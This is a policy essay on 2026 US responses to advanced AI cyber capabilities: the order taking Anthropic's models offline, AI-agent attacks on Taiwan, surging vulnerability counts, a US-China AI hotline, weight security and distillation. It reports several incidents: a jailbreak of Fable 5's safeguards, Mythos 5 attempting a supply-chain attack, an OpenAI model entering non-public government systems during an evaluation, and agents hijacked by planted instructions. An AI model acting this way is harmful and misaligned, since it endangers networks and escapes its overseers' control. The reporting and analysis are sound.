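Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day after the order. The company trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reported their view of the old safeguards accurately, the government's experts had little reason to want Fable 5 offline.

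On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which also lifted the licence requirement for foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The same day, OpenAI began a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 model after a government review, and objected to such reviews becoming the norm. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

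In return, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work with the testers, and provide computing power for government research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. The government and the company had argued for more than two weeks without an agreed way to settle these points.

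### Improvised, or fast?

Most published commentary describes the June order as improvised. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) compares it to a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went. Rasser objects that the government privately took one technology company's word over another's. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that passing such a review depends at least as much on good relations with the government as on safety.

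The US administration chose voluntary testing on 2 June. Ten days later it issued an order under a compulsory power that, according to an export control expert, the Commerce Department had never used before. A person who spoke to Reuters said the administration had also approved Fable 5 within the previous few weeks. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. A review might have caught the most embarrassing consequence, which was that an order meant to protect the country from hackers took Mythos 5 from people who protect its networks. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts learned on 19 June that they would lose the model. The NSA may still have had earlier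 versions, which the order didn't cover.

The legal basis was improvised too. Export controls cover the transfer of technology, such as source code, but a person who types a question to Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the model. Harvard Law Review notes that the Commerce Department had previously ruled that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. On 18 June members of Congress wrote to Lutnick about what they called "a significant new application" of these powers (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June.

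It is harder to show that the order continued the Pentagon's quarrel with the company. The administration restricted OpenAI's new model in the same month, and OpenAI had no feud with Hegseth. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 27 June, credits Lutnick and Bessent with helping to calm the dispute. An official who wanted revenge could have kept Fable 5 offline for much longer. But the Pentagon, which had called the company a security risk in March, still had to approve the model's return in June, as did the NSA.

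The episode also supports a more favourable reading. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. He also said that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models (S&P Global, 2026). The government acted within about a day of hearing of a possible danger, whereas many government responses to new technology take years. The company complied within hours, repaired the weakness and promised closer cooperation, and the government withdrew the order after 18 days.

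A quick, reversible order can be reasonable even when the danger is unlikely. Suppose officials thought there was a 5% chance that Amazon had found the first sign of a universal jailbreak. An order would still be worth giving if the harm it prevented were more than 20 times the harm caused by the shutdown. This argument is stronger for Fable 5, which anyone could use, than for Mythos 5, whose users were mostly defenders.

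The episode shows that the government was quick at the last two steps of the chain, deciding and acting. Two American companies did the noticing, first when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and then when Amazon reported the jailbreak. Assessment was the weak step. Kessler said that the government had evaluated the risk, but the public has not seen the evaluation, and the only detailed comparison came from Anthropic. The response also looks slower when measured from April. Before acting, the administration had known for about two months that Anthropic's models could find and exploit flaws unusually well, and had spent that time moving between strict licensing and voluntary tests.

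The government was fast in June mainly because Anthropic obeyed. The company believed the order was unjustified, and lawyers had good arguments that it was unlawful, but Anthropic switched the models off before any court had considered the order. A company that fought it might have kept its model online for weeks.

### If the model had been Chinese

Few of these steps would have been available to Washington if a Chinese company had built Mythos. The answer depends partly on whether the company kept its model private or published the weights:

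| What happened in 2026 | Chinese model, kept private | Chinese model, open-weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer announced the capability and gave defenders early access | Only if the developer chose to | Only if the developer chose to, and only until it published the weights |
| The NSA tested it on classified networks | Not without stealing a copy | Yes, on its own computers after release |
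| The government ordered the model offline | Only for users in the United States | No, because nobody can recall the copies |
| The developer strengthened the safeguards | Only if the developer or Beijing wanted to | Yes, but users could remove them |
| The Pentagon removed the developer's products | Yes | Yes |

The NSA could hardly have tested a private Chinese model as a paying customer, because it would have had to send details of classified American networks to a server in China. Stealing a copy would have avoided that problem, but it would have taken time and might have failed.

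If a Chinese company had built the model, Washington could not have sent an equivalent of Lutnick's letter. Export controls restrict what Americans send abroad, and a Chinese company doesn't need an American licence to serve customers outside American jurisdiction. Washington could have banned the model at home, but that would have kept it from American defenders and law-abiding businesses while leaving it available to the foreign hackers it was worried about. The bargaining of late June would have been difficult too. Anthropic was anxious to return to a market that the US government controlled, whereas a Chinese company with most of its customers elsewhere would have had less reason to retrain its classifiers.

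The supply-chain designation is the one measure that transfers easily to a rival's AI. Its legal definition refers to adversaries and sabotage, which fits a company under a rival government's control much better than it fits Anthropic. But the designation only keeps the product out of the Pentagon's own systems, and doesn't stop the rival from using the model against them.

The United States responded to GLM-5.3 by testing it, and CAISI's assessment came out 34 days after the model's release. In June, the government had taken an American model off the market three days after its release. Even if CAISI had finished testing GLM-5.3 in three days, no official could have ordered the model offline.

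The April warning from Mythos Preview still helped against Chinese models, because it gave Washington about four months' notice before GLM-5.3 made a similar ability to build attacks available to anyone. For 18 days of that time, the June order kept Mythos 5 from many of the people who could have used it to prepare.

### Britain and the Five Eyes

Britain did more than any other foreign government to find out for itself what the models could do. Its AI institute, AISI, helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. AISI could do this work because Anthropic, a leading American company, considered it useful and was willing to give it access. This gave Britain information that most governments could not get.

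The arrangement depended on Washington as well as Anthropic. The June order made no exception for allies and treated British government scientists testing the model for dangers like any other foreign nationals. According to Straight Arrow, it cut off AISI's access to Mythos. When the US government lifted its controls on 30 June, Anthropic had already restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations but was still working with officials on access for its international partners, and AISI had no way to speed this up except to ask.

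On 22 June, while the order was still in force, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning. Defense One reports the alliance's view that frontier AI could sharply change cyber threats within months by letting both attackers and defenders move faster. This warning was more useful than the US threat assessment of March because it gave a rough date. For example, a power company planning to replace its old software over three years now had a reason to hurry. But the warning came more than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and by then an attentive security manager would have already learned this from the news.

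The timing also exposed a problem inside the alliance, because the United States was urging everyone to prepare for AI-assisted attacks just after its own order had taken a leading model from British testers. The order covered every foreigner and did not single out Britain. The officials who wrote it in a day seem to have been thinking about China and Russia, and a blanket order was simpler than one with exceptions. An ally that depends on American models has to plan for such accidents as well as for hostile attacks.

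### The European Union

The European Union spent part of 2026 trying to get access to Mythos. This was a sensible response, because European officials could not judge the danger to their banks and power grids from press reports alone. But their position was weak because governments can set conditions for products sold on their markets, and Anthropic never put Mythos on public sale. The company decided who could join Project Glasswing, and after 12 June the US Commerce Department decided which foreigners could use Mythos 5.

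Europe would have had this problem even if every American official had wished it well. During the June dispute, Anthropic was negotiating with the Commerce Department, and its most urgent task was to satisfy American security agencies. A foreign regulator's request for a copy of the model was a lower priority. Britain's experience suggests that a capable testing body can improve a government's chances of getting access, since a company benefits from sharing a model with people who can find its faults. It also shows that a government can lose this kind of access in an evening.

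European governments could begin defending themselves without waiting for Mythos, by testing the strongest open-weight models on their own computers and assuming that the best American models were several months ahead. This would give a rougher estimate of the danger, but no foreign government could withdraw their access to the open-weight models.

### China

In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article that named American models as a threat. China's was the only government discussed here for which Mythos belonged to a rival in the full sense. British and European officials worried mainly about losing access to Mythos and about criminals or hostile states obtaining something similar. Chen had to consider that the US government might use the models against China.

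He could have found grounds for this in the American press. Since April, Axios had been reporting that the NSA, which spies on foreign communications, used Mythos Preview. Warner then said publicly that the model could break into classified systems in hours. American officials later said he had exaggerated, but a Chinese analyst would have had to wonder whether the correction was true or meant to reassure. The argument about Fable 5's safeguards would not have reassured the analyst either, since the NSA had used Mythos models, which had fewer safeguards.

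Chinese officials probably saw the June order differently too. Washington was hurriedly trying to keep a hacking tool from Chinese military intelligence, but they could have read the order as a decision to reserve the tool for the United States. The 26 June list of approved users would have fitted that reading, since American organisations regained access before anyone else.

Chen runs a security service, and like his counterparts elsewhere, he benefits when people take foreign threats seriously. His article is therefore better evidence of what Beijing wanted to say than of how dangerous it believed the models were. The article is also only a statement, and any practical response by his ministry is likely to be secret. The visible Chinese activity came from two companies, Qihoo 360 with its Tulongfeng system and Z.ai with GLM-5.3. Neither company needed an order from Beijing to want a product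 like Mythos, so their work doesn't show that the Chinese government had a plan. But Chen could have used their systems to test what an American model could do to Chinese networks. If the strongest model were Chinese, Washington would have to rely on American companies in the same way.

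## Can a government protect its country from attacks that use a rival's AI?

If a Chinese company had developed Mythos, Washington could not have ordered the company to take it offline, but Washington could still have helped to repair American software. Repairing a flaw stops any attacker from using it, whether a Chinese spy, a criminal with a downloaded model or a runaway AI. A government can therefore start on defence before it knows who will attack or what they are planning, and without the rival's cooperation. A rival is also unlikely to treat a software update as a provocation.

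However, many of the systems that need defending aren't run by the government. Private companies own much of a rich country's power supply, banking and telephone network, and volunteers maintain some of the free software these companies depend on. Officials can warn the owners, pay for improvements and sometimes set rules, but the owners do most of the defensive work. Taiwan's National Security Bureau said that in 2025 hackers had probed the industrial control systems of energy companies and disrupted major hospitals with ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays. The hackers had also sold stolen medical data, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

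### The July 2026 intrusion in Taiwan

In early July 2026, a hacking system with up to eight AI agents attacked Taiwanese government networks for four days. It mapped 21 systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Dream, the Israeli security company that uncovered the campaign. The agents also looked for weaknesses at the nuclear safety agency, government suppliers and at least seven energy companies. Taiwan has not reported any disruption.

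Dream learned of the campaign from an online archive of nearly 1,400 files, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. The figures are therefore Dream's interpretation of the attackers' own records, and Dream sells cyber defence. It declined to share the data with Reuters, according to Blanchard and Satter's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). But Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed on 13 August that hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July.

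Dream called the attack "near-autonomous", which seems about right. Once people had set the system up, it could change its approach when something failed and work on many targets at the same time. But Dream thought that building it had taken considerable human skill, and Cris Thomas, a security researcher, pointed out to Reuters that somebody had to choose the target and set the objective. The ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI agents, though some experts called the attack fully autonomous.

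Dream could not determine which AI model the agents used, so it is unclear whether the model was Chinese. The attackers' identity is also uncertain. CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that internal documents were in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and that experts therefore suspected a Chinese link. Neither Taiwan nor Dream would confirm one. The script is weak evidence, because people outside China also use it and an attacker can leave misleading documents.

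Taiwan's monitoring units noticed the attack in July, and its National Institute of Cyber Security began issuing warnings on 20 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). If the four-day attack took place at the start of the month, as the technology news site Tom's Hardware (2026) reports, the warnings came about two weeks after it ended. The ministry says the affected agencies have completed their response and that it has strengthened monitoring. These steps didn't require identifying the attacker or the model, but they couldn't recover the stolen records.

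Few governments have had more practice defending against a rival's cyberattacks than Taiwan's. Its National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day in 2025. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes meetings in July at which Taiwanese officials and companies kept mentioning the 2024 figure of 2.4 million without any real alarm. They may have been right not to worry about the number itself, since it includes failed attempts. But a defender used to millions of attempts a day may find it harder to spot the few that matter.

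### Attackers who run their own models

Hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state have more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI, according to TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports that TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs showing such hackers using DeepSeek throughout their operations. AI may not have caused the whole increase, because the groups may also have hired more people or received new orders.

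The hackers chose DeepSeek because it was fairly capable and cheap to run, and had weak safeguards. TeamT5 had not yet recorded an attack using the more powerful Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers. A government that watches only the strongest models could therefore miss the ones that attackers use most.

When hackers use a model through its developer's service, their requests pass through the developer's computers. This allowed Anthropic to detect and disrupt a campaign in which Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes the attacks. If hackers download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, the developer can't see what they do, close their account or warn the victims, and a foreign government has no company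 records to ask for. Lee adds that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal misuse anyway.

Even with a hosted model, the public may learn about misuse only by luck. The security firm CyCraft learned from thousands of screenshots on a public shared drive that a small company selling hacking tools had used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. Dream also learned about the Taiwan campaign from files it found online. This kind of evidence misses attackers who protect their files better, so the published cases probably understate how much hackers use AI.

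AI may also make it harder to identify attackers, which analysts often do by comparing the attackers' software with software from earlier attacks. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, discusses a report by the security company Bitdefender on seven spying programs that one group used against Central Asian governments. Two of the programs had a similar overall design but were written in different programming languages. Bitdefender suspects the group gave an AI the same specification twice, though it concedes the similarity isn't conclusive. If a group can easily write new software for each target, analysts will have fewer matches to work with. They can still succeed, since Bitdefender linked all seven programs to one group and had medium confidence that the group was connected to China.

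In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind two hacking platforms built by a Chinese contractor. The contractor had been operating since May 2018, and its clients included China's security ministry and army. The seizure shows that American investigators can still trace a large operation, at least after several years. It stopped the platforms because they depended on domains that the US government could take away, but a hacker in China can run a model on their own computer without any such domain.

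The players in the Los Angeles exercise found that a government struggles to choose a response when it can't identify its attacker. This uncertainty hampers defence less, though a defender who recognises the group has a better idea of what it will try next.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Researchers published more than twice as many software flaws in the first ten and a half months of 2026 as in the whole of the previous year. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that one tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by 14 November, against 48,150 in all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 the day before, and thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the increase. The increase is partly good news, because software owners can't fix flaws they don't know about.

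Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published flaws, and this share has stayed steady. But the number of published flaws has doubled, so the same share now means about 1,400 exploited flaws out of the 100,222 that VulnCheck had counted in 2026, up from about 670 out of 48,150 in 2025.

Other counts suggest a smaller increase. In *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, Hinton (2026) reports that additions to CISA's list of flaws known to be exploited rose 37% in a year, while published flaws rose 105%. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google researchers counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. That is a 67% rise in the monthly rate. The counts use different definitions and none is complete, but they all suggest more work for defenders.

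The people who run computer systems also have to decide what to fix first. In October Microsoft published 1,415 flaws, up from an average of about 100 a month before June. Attackers had exploited one of the 1,415. A hospital can install many of the fixes in one bundle, but its staff must still check that the bundle doesn't break the pharmacy system. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) argues that people who run systems should consider more than severity scores, including whether attackers are using a flaw, whether their own systems are exposed and how much damage an attack would do. CISA's list helps with the first of these, but it includes a flaw only after attackers have used it.

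Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Google's researchers think hackers are using AI to exploit recently fixed flaws faster, and that this explains more of the increase than a large number of previously unknown flaws does. The credit-rating agency Moody's found in October that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days after a fix came out to build a working attack, and AI cuts this to 2. An owner who installs the fix after 90 days would be exposed for 88 days instead of 60, and a careful owner who installs it after 7 days would be exposed for 5 days instead of none.

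Project Glasswing shows how far fixing can fall behind. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's count of the 7,349 entries in the ledger on 2 November:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
| --- | --- |
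| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Only 4% of the 5,276 valid, distinct flaws were marked fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that fixes had risen by just 15 since early September, while Anthropic's total of reported and unreported findings had risen by nearly 12,000.

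The patching record is somewhat better than this. Anthropic (2026) says on its dashboard that it has disclosed 5,087 flaws and knows of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the higher patch count includes fixes from maintainers who never replied to Anthropic's report. Neither number covers flaws that large companies such as Microsoft found and fixed in their own products. VulnCheck also sells data on software flaws, so it has an interest in the debate. Even so, more than 4,000 disclosed flaws have no known fix.

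People have to check the possible flaws that AI finds, and there aren't enough people to do it. By October, Anthropic's scans of open-source software had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, but the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor.

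VulnCheck attributes the growing number of duplicates to other people finding and fixing the same flaws as Anthropic while its reports are pending. If VulnCheck is right, a rival's model could find those flaws too, which makes leaving them unfixed more dangerous. But attackers have so far exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, which suggests that most are hard to exploit or not worth the effort.

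### What AI does for defenders

Companies that can check and repair their own software have gained the most from AI. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Glasswing partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. The estimate relies partly on a survey of partners, so outsiders can't check it as they can the public ledger. In May, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster. It also reported that Mythos Preview had helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

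Smaller organisations can keep up if someone checks the findings first. KIberblick's publisher uses AI to search for flaws in open-source software and confirms each one before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80% of them are now fixed. This effort is much smaller than Anthropic's, and the publisher reported the figures itself. But the results suggest a government could get more fixes by paying people to check reports and write repairs than by paying for more searches.

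Researchers at Talos, the security research unit of the American company Cisco, expect the surge in published flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. If so, defenders may face a few difficult years rather than a permanent disadvantage. They can also see their own source code, which attackers often can't. However, programmers keep writing new code, and AI-generated patches sometimes introduce new flaws. Old equipment may also stay vulnerable because its manufacturer has stopped issuing fixes or gone out of business.

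Besides patching software, an organisation can limit what a single stolen password opens, keep backups offline and watch for intruders. Uren reports that CISA recently staged a break-in at an organisation in the American water sector, whose staff detected it and responded. The test shows that an organisation outside the federal government can do this, though many small water companies probably could not. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs expected patching work to double in the second half of 2026. It advised organisations to automate more of this work, use defensive AI tools and write deadlines for fixes into supplier contracts. Such contracts are one way for a government to influence private suppliers without a new law.

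### Why biological attacks are harder to defend against

Once a developer has fixed a program, copying the fix costs almost nothing. A vaccine takes more work, because after scientists design it, they must test it on people, factories must make every dose and health workers must inject it. Doctors also can't restore a patient from a backup, as engineers can restore a computer.

The fastest response so far was to COVID-19. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later, on 2 December. By then the disease had killed about 1.5 million people, by official counts. Since 2021 the G7 governments have aimed to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, but they have not yet shown they can do it in a real pandemic.

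Even 100 days could be too long. Suppose a virus has infected 1,000 people when doctors identify it, and infections double every five days. In 100 days they would double 20 times, reaching about a billion if nothing slowed the spread. If masks, isolation and better ventilation slowed the doubling time to 25 days, infections would double only four times, to 16,000. Early detection helps too, but less. Identifying the virus at 1,000 infections instead of 32,000 gains the time it takes to double five times, which is 25 days at the original speed.

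Detection depends on hospitals and laboratories that may not recognise a new disease, especially if its first symptoms look like flu. Testing sewage can reveal a virus before many patients seek help. But most of these tests look for known viruses, and a method that reads all the genetic material in a sample works only once enough people are infected to leave a detectable trace. An attacker could also release a disease in several cities at once, so that it was already widespread by the time a laboratory first identified it.

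Some preparations work against many diseases. Governments can stockpile reusable respirators years in advance to protect hospital staff from an unfamiliar airborne virus before a vaccine exists. Vaccine technology that researchers can adapt quickly is also valuable, but the US government has cut its support for one of the fastest kinds. In August 2025 the health department announced that it was winding down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type Britain authorised in 2020. The department said these vaccines protected poorly against upper-airway infections and that it would fund other kinds. Those may prove better, but mRNA vaccines had already been developed quickly in an emergency.

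Governments can also try to stop an attacker from getting the material. Companies that make DNA to order often compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences. Microsoft researchers reported in the journal Science in October 2025 that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that some screening programs missed them. Developers updated the programs, but about 3% of the designs most likely to work still got through. Like software, screening has to be patched as flaws are found, and it depends on private companies. It offers no protection if an attacker finds a supplier that doesn't screen orders.

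### Chinese models inside American companies

American companies are also bringing a rival's AI into the country. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the spread of Chinese open-weight models in American business. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, an article in The Record, start-ups and large companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The chairs' examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

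Much of this alarm would make more sense if the companies were sending their data to China. If a company runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the Chinese developer can't read the data or switch the model off. By contrast, customers of Fable 5 lost their model overnight in June. An American open model would have protected them just as well as a Chinese one, but that is a reason to build better American models, which the chairs also want.

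A rival's model can be unsafe even when it runs on domestic computers. Its developer could have trained it to write insecure code in rare circumstances, and a company's tests might not cover those circumstances. Even if the developer intended no harm, a model can be easy for outsiders to misuse. In 2025 CAISI found that agents built on one DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them. An agent that reads customers' emails could encounter such instructions every day.

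How much this matters depends on what the model is allowed to do. If a travel company's Chinese model drafts a bad reply, a customer is annoyed and the company can switch suppliers. A model that helps run a power grid could contribute to a blackout, and engineers might need years to replace it safely. The chairs' proposal to keep Chinese models out of sensitive infrastructure is therefore easier to defend than a general warning about American companies using them. Banning the models throughout the country would cost businesses money and would not stop foreign hackers from using them.

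## What could a government do to stop, slow or restrain the rival?

Repairing software limits the damage a rival's AI can do, but leaves the rival free to build a stronger one. To slow the rival, a government can talk to it, guard the models the rival copies, cut off its supply of chips, negotiate limits or sabotage its projects. The milder measures are cheaper and easier to reverse, but most need the rival's cooperation or take a long time to have much effect.

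### A hotline for AI incidents

Xi Jinping, China's president, paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in terminology. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) used "Super Intelligence (SI)" because Trump dislikes the term AI, while China's State Council used "AI". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said the next round would be in November, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the countries would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

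Once it exists, a hotline is faster than any other option and costs almost nothing. If a Chinese company lost control of a hacking agent, Beijing could warn Washington within hours and explain that the intrusions were not a Chinese attack. Players in the Los Angeles exercise badly needed that information. But a hotline only helps if the other government is willing to use it. A government would not call to reveal an attack it had ordered, and one whose own lab had lost control might wait, hoping to fix the problem quietly.

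EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the two governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Washington could not tell from the published terms whether it had to alert Beijing.

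After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence ministers, and China declined.

There is no public evidence yet that the AI channel works. In mid-November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries were still establishing it. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, described the next round of the dialogue as still due that month. Abiri wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had put pre-release checks on the expected American agenda, but China's public summary didn't mention them.

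Trump has shown little interest in going further. On 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and said, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he also announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies, some of whose peers had called for a slowdown.

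None of this rules out the hotline, since a country can report accidents without sharing its technology. But Trump refuses wider cooperation on the grounds that the United States is ahead. If China took the lead, Washington would have more reason to want an agreement, and Beijing could refuse on the same grounds.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that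 use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is broader than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is also very hard to check, because neither country will let the other inspect its command systems.

### Guarding the weights

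A rival that steals a model's weights gets the capability without having to build it. Suppose, as before, that a home company is seven months ahead and its government needs nine months to respond. A theft on the first day would leave the country exposed for nine months instead of two.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a thief could copy in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to ten megabits a second, copying takes about nine days, and its security staff have a much better chance of noticing. Anthropic has used limits of this kind since 2025. Companies can also give fewer employees access to the weights and watch for insiders working for someone else.

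American counter-espionage seems to be behind. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Outsiders can't easily check this, because agencies rarely publicise the thefts they prevent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, also describes the companies as vulnerable, saying that a spy could follow most companies' AI projects with one previously unknown flaw in Slack, the workplace messaging service, or in the iPhone. That would give the spy plans and conversations rather than the weights, which companies usually protect better.

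Stronger protection has drawbacks. Staff work more slowly if they need permission to access a model, and a company that stops hiring foreigners loses talent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a large fraction of the top researchers in any American project to build superintelligence would have to be Chinese nationals. Protection also takes time. A company can limit its outgoing traffic within weeks, but it would need help from national security agencies to reach the top level of RAND's 2024 security scale, at which it should withstand the best efforts of the most capable states.

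A rival that steals a model still needs chips to run it. Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, raises the possibility in the article *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China could not compete with the United States even if it had the same models, because it has less computing power. The shortage would matter most for plans that require millions of copies of a model. A hacking team that needs only a few copies could run them on a modest number of chips.

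### Distillation

A company can also learn from a rival's model without stealing it. In distillation, engineers send a strong model many questions, record its answers (and its reasoning, when available), and train their own model on the results. AI developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over Chinese companies doing it with American models whose terms of use forbid it.

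In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI formally accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew.

| Company | American models it copied from, among others | What it was improving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Claude 3.7, GPT-4o, Grok 4 | R1 and V3 |
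| Moonshot AI | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o | Kimi K3 and K2 |
| Alibaba | Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | the Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Pro | M2 |
| StepFun | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Step 4 |
| Z.ai | GPT-5.5 | its own models |

American companies block users in China, so the Chinese developers reach the models through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of go-betweens called "transfer stations". Some buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them across teams. If one route closes, their software switches to another. The advisory also says that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own programming and tried to trick it into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

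The agencies published conclusions but not logs, and some of their dates are hard to reconcile. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, eight months after R1. The agencies may have meant a later version of V3, which DeepSeek kept updating, but copying Sonnet 4.5 for that version would still fall outside the period they give.

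Fable 5 was open to the public for three days in June 2026 and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 later in July. If Moonshot did extract "significant" data from Fable 5 for Kimi K3, as claimed, it had less than five weeks to do so. That would mean a model can begin to help a competitor almost as soon as customers can use it, although Moonshot may have used the data only to refine a model that was nearly finished.

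Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, and the advisory calls it "legitimate and useful" in research. So the American complaint rests mainly on the breaches of the terms of use, the fake accounts and the scale of the copying.

How much distillation helps is harder to establish. The advisory calls it the "core" of the companies' development strategy and reports that it makes their development significantly faster and cheaper. If distillation saves Chinese companies four months, stopping it could add up to four months to Washington's lead time, but if it saves them two weeks, the effort would hardly be worthwhile.

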